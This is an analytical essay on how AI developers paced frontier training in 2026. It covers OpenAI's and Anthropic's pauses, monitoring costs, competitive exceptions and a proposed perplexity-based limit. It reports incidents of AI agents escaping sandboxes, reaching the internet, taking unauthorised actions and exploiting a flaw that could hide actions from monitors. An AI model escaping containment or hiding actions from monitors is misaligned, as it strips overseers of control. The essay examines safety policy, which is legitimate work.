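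Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can be risky because the model often has tools and may find an unintended way to earn the reward. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

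Anthropic took similar steps that summer. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also introduced a version of the "cannot rule out" rule for individual training runs. When its monitoring raises a top-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff had seen no need to stop the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack. A short interruption does much less harm than a serious break-in, so the new rule makes sense even if most alarms are false.

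The monitoring itself is more expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Suppose it costs $200 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage. It is then worth the cost if the chance of such an attack is above 0.2% a year, or above 0.4% if the monitoring would catch only half of such attacks.

Two weeks were not enough to prevent another escape. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used.

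The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that the monitors would notice only after an agent was online.

Outside reviewers also found problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a flaw they had found in a trial review earlier in the year could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by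 its agents.

During the September pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, the model had done worse in safety tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far. The added risk of a new system can therefore rise from one model to the next even as safety research advances, whereas in the timing models described earlier it falls steadily. OpenAI also still had to work out how to use and secure the unreleased model internally.

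These decisions best fit the case for holding off while investigating and strengthening defences. OpenAI's stated conditions for restarting concerned its own safeguards, which affect r. It did not claim that it had to resume in order to build an AI strong enough to stop a dangerous system elsewhere. The pauses also resemble Liski and Salanié's policy of retreating first and returning later, but under that policy the return depends on how long nothing has gone wrong, whereas OpenAI returned after making repairs.

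### An exception for competitors

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

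The argument for an exception is that stopping alone may let a less careful company take the lead. Amodei adds that a leading company can draw others towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

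Suppose the next system from a careful company, such as Anthropic, has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 10% chance. If the careful company stops, the total risk is 10%. If both build and the risks are independent, the total is 14.5%. Continuing makes people safer only if the careful company's influence cuts the rival's risk almost in half, to below about 5.3%.

The result is different if only the first system matters, perhaps because whoever builds it can stop anyone else from building another. The careful company then replaces a 10% risk with a 5% risk by finishing first. The argument for the exception is therefore much stronger for someone who believes the first builder would have that power, while for anyone else it depends on how widely good practices spread.

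In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate. He also points out that a company in second place can still set a good example. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is weaker.

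The exception could also make pauses very rare. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, a company with this exception would almost never have to stop. If every company had it, none would have to stop in a close race, even if all would prefer a joint pause.

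Anthropic has delayed some work while its rivals were close. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. On 30 November he announced that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if safety progress fell short.

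Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see training start. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The blog still accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors on 26 October, and a false disclosure could have legal consequences.

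The blog also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Postponing the next model does not reduce the risk from models people are already using.

The delay fits the case for lowering r before building. It doesn't fit a strict reading of the competitive exception, because a company that paused only when it was well ahead might not have delayed. A voluntary delay gives rivals less assurance than a binding promise, so in a trust dilemma it may not persuade them to pause too.

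### Calls for a slower pace

In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in his first essay on pacing, were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

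He thinks a slowdown is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, when models were too weak to show most of the behaviour that worries researchers. He writes that studying those models to learn about advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles Bostrom's for pausing once a powerful system exists, and it has the same weakness if that system is already dangerous in the laboratory.

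Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. In September, Axios reported that President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong, smart president. Trump later signed a voluntary accord with several AI companies. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his own proposal for independent evaluators inside each company.

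Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can slow down without a common rule. This may be enough when the danger comes from the company's own model and the company recognises it, but it doesn't help if another developer underestimates the risk from its own model and keeps building, since a catastrophe from any one system would harm everyone.

Lifland criticises Amodei from the other side and wants a full pause in research and development. A six-week delay is short given how fast the field is moving. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year minus six weeks would still bring as much progress as about 21 months at the old rate. The delay also affects only one stage of training, so it may remove less than six weeks of progress.

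Whether even a short delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly an existing dangerous system would be likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose p is 10%, and a new system would add a 2% risk but prevent three out of five catastrophes from a dangerous system. If research halves the added risk every year, waiting six weeks lowers it by about 0.15 percentage points. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the delay adds about 0.07 points of risk that the new system could have removed, so waiting is better. At a rate of 0.5, it adds about 0.34 points, so building sooner is better. Amodei does not present Anthropic's next model as a defence against a particular dangerous system, so the second case is not an argument against this delay.

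Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that staff can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait, once they have checked that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large increase in capability and to let the authorities extend it.

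The break-ins suggest that 14 days may be too short to notice a problem by chance. If noticing one takes three months on average, and is equally likely to happen on any day, the chance of noticing it is 14% within 14 days, 48% within 60 days and 63% within 90 days. A deliberate search can be much faster, as when Anthropic found its three incidents within a day, so the value of the wait depends heavily on what researchers do during it.

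Amodei also wants developers to assess risks before they start training a frontier model and before they use it internally, not just before they release it. Regulators could block training or use if the safeguards were inadequate. This would move the decision closer to when a model could first become dangerous, and developers would no longer make it alone.

### Should limits be fixed in advance?

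A developer that waits until the last moment to set its limits will set them when stopping is hardest, because by then it may have spent billions of dollars on a model and have a rival close behind. Setting limits earlier could make it easier to stop, but they may turn out to be too strict or too loose.

Guillouet and Martimort show why even a crude cap on early actions can help. As in *Acting in the Darkness*, people may already have passed the tipping point, but in their model a series of officials take turns deciding how fast to go. Each official starts with the same belief about whether it has been passed, and ignores the evidence from the time that has gone by without a catastrophe.

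Suppose there was initially a 10% chance that the tipping point had already been passed, and the hazard rate beyond it is 0.5 a year. After three years without a disaster, the chance should be down to 2.4%, but a new official who ignores those years still puts it at 10%. In this model, going further makes no difference if the tipping point has already been passed, so the official underestimates how much there is to protect and acts too boldly. Nobody could write down the right action for every possible history, but people could agree on a cap for the early period.

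If the correct initial probability is q and officials believe it is p, the cap reduces early action by an amount that depends partly on (p − q) / (1 − p). When q is 10%, this factor is 0.125 if officials believe the probability is 20%, and 1.25 if they believe it is 60%. The case for a cap can therefore grow much faster than the officials' bias.

Guillouet and Martimort prove that a cap helps when officials are too pessimistic and the furthest possible tipping point is very near or very far away. If officials are too confident that they have not passed the tipping point, they may be too cautious, and a minimum level of action could be better than a cap.

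The first result fits a developer that overestimates the chance that a rival already has a dangerous system and concludes that caution is pointless. The second is harder to apply, because a developer that sees no danger today may also think the threshold is far away, and so move too fast. The model doesn't include that mistake, because everyone in it agrees on where the tipping point would be if it is still ahead. Like Liski and Salanié's model, it also assumes that going further can't reduce an existing danger.

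Guillouet and Martimort add that institutions that preserve knowledge when staff change have less need for crude caps. Independent evaluators who stay inside an AI company for years could preserve that knowledge by keeping a record of earlier warnings and how the company responded.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. Pachocki thinks that AI could help make fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027 and that safety work might not keep up.

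He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with lower values meaning better predictions. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

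A limit on perplexity would apply before anyone had discovered a particular dangerous ability, which is useful if tests might miss it. But more reasoning time can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). He doesn't specify what the first limit would be or when it would start, and no company had signed an agreement when he published the proposal.

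Developers would also need a common way to measure perplexity. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 80. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.62. A rule against going below 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first, although they predict the passage equally well. Measuring error over the whole passage instead of per token would remove this particular difference.

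Pachocki accepts that publishing the scores also gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, which can make a race more dangerous. Inspectors could instead confirm only that each company was below the limit.

A fixed limit would also need a rule for emergencies. If a dangerous system were spreading and only a stronger AI could stop it, a strict limit could prevent developers from building that AI in time. But if any developer could exceed the limit whenever it suspected such a danger, the limit would fail in the situation it was meant for. Requiring several developers or independent evaluators to agree first would make it less likely that a false alarm leads a developer to exceed the limit, but it would also slow the response to a real danger.
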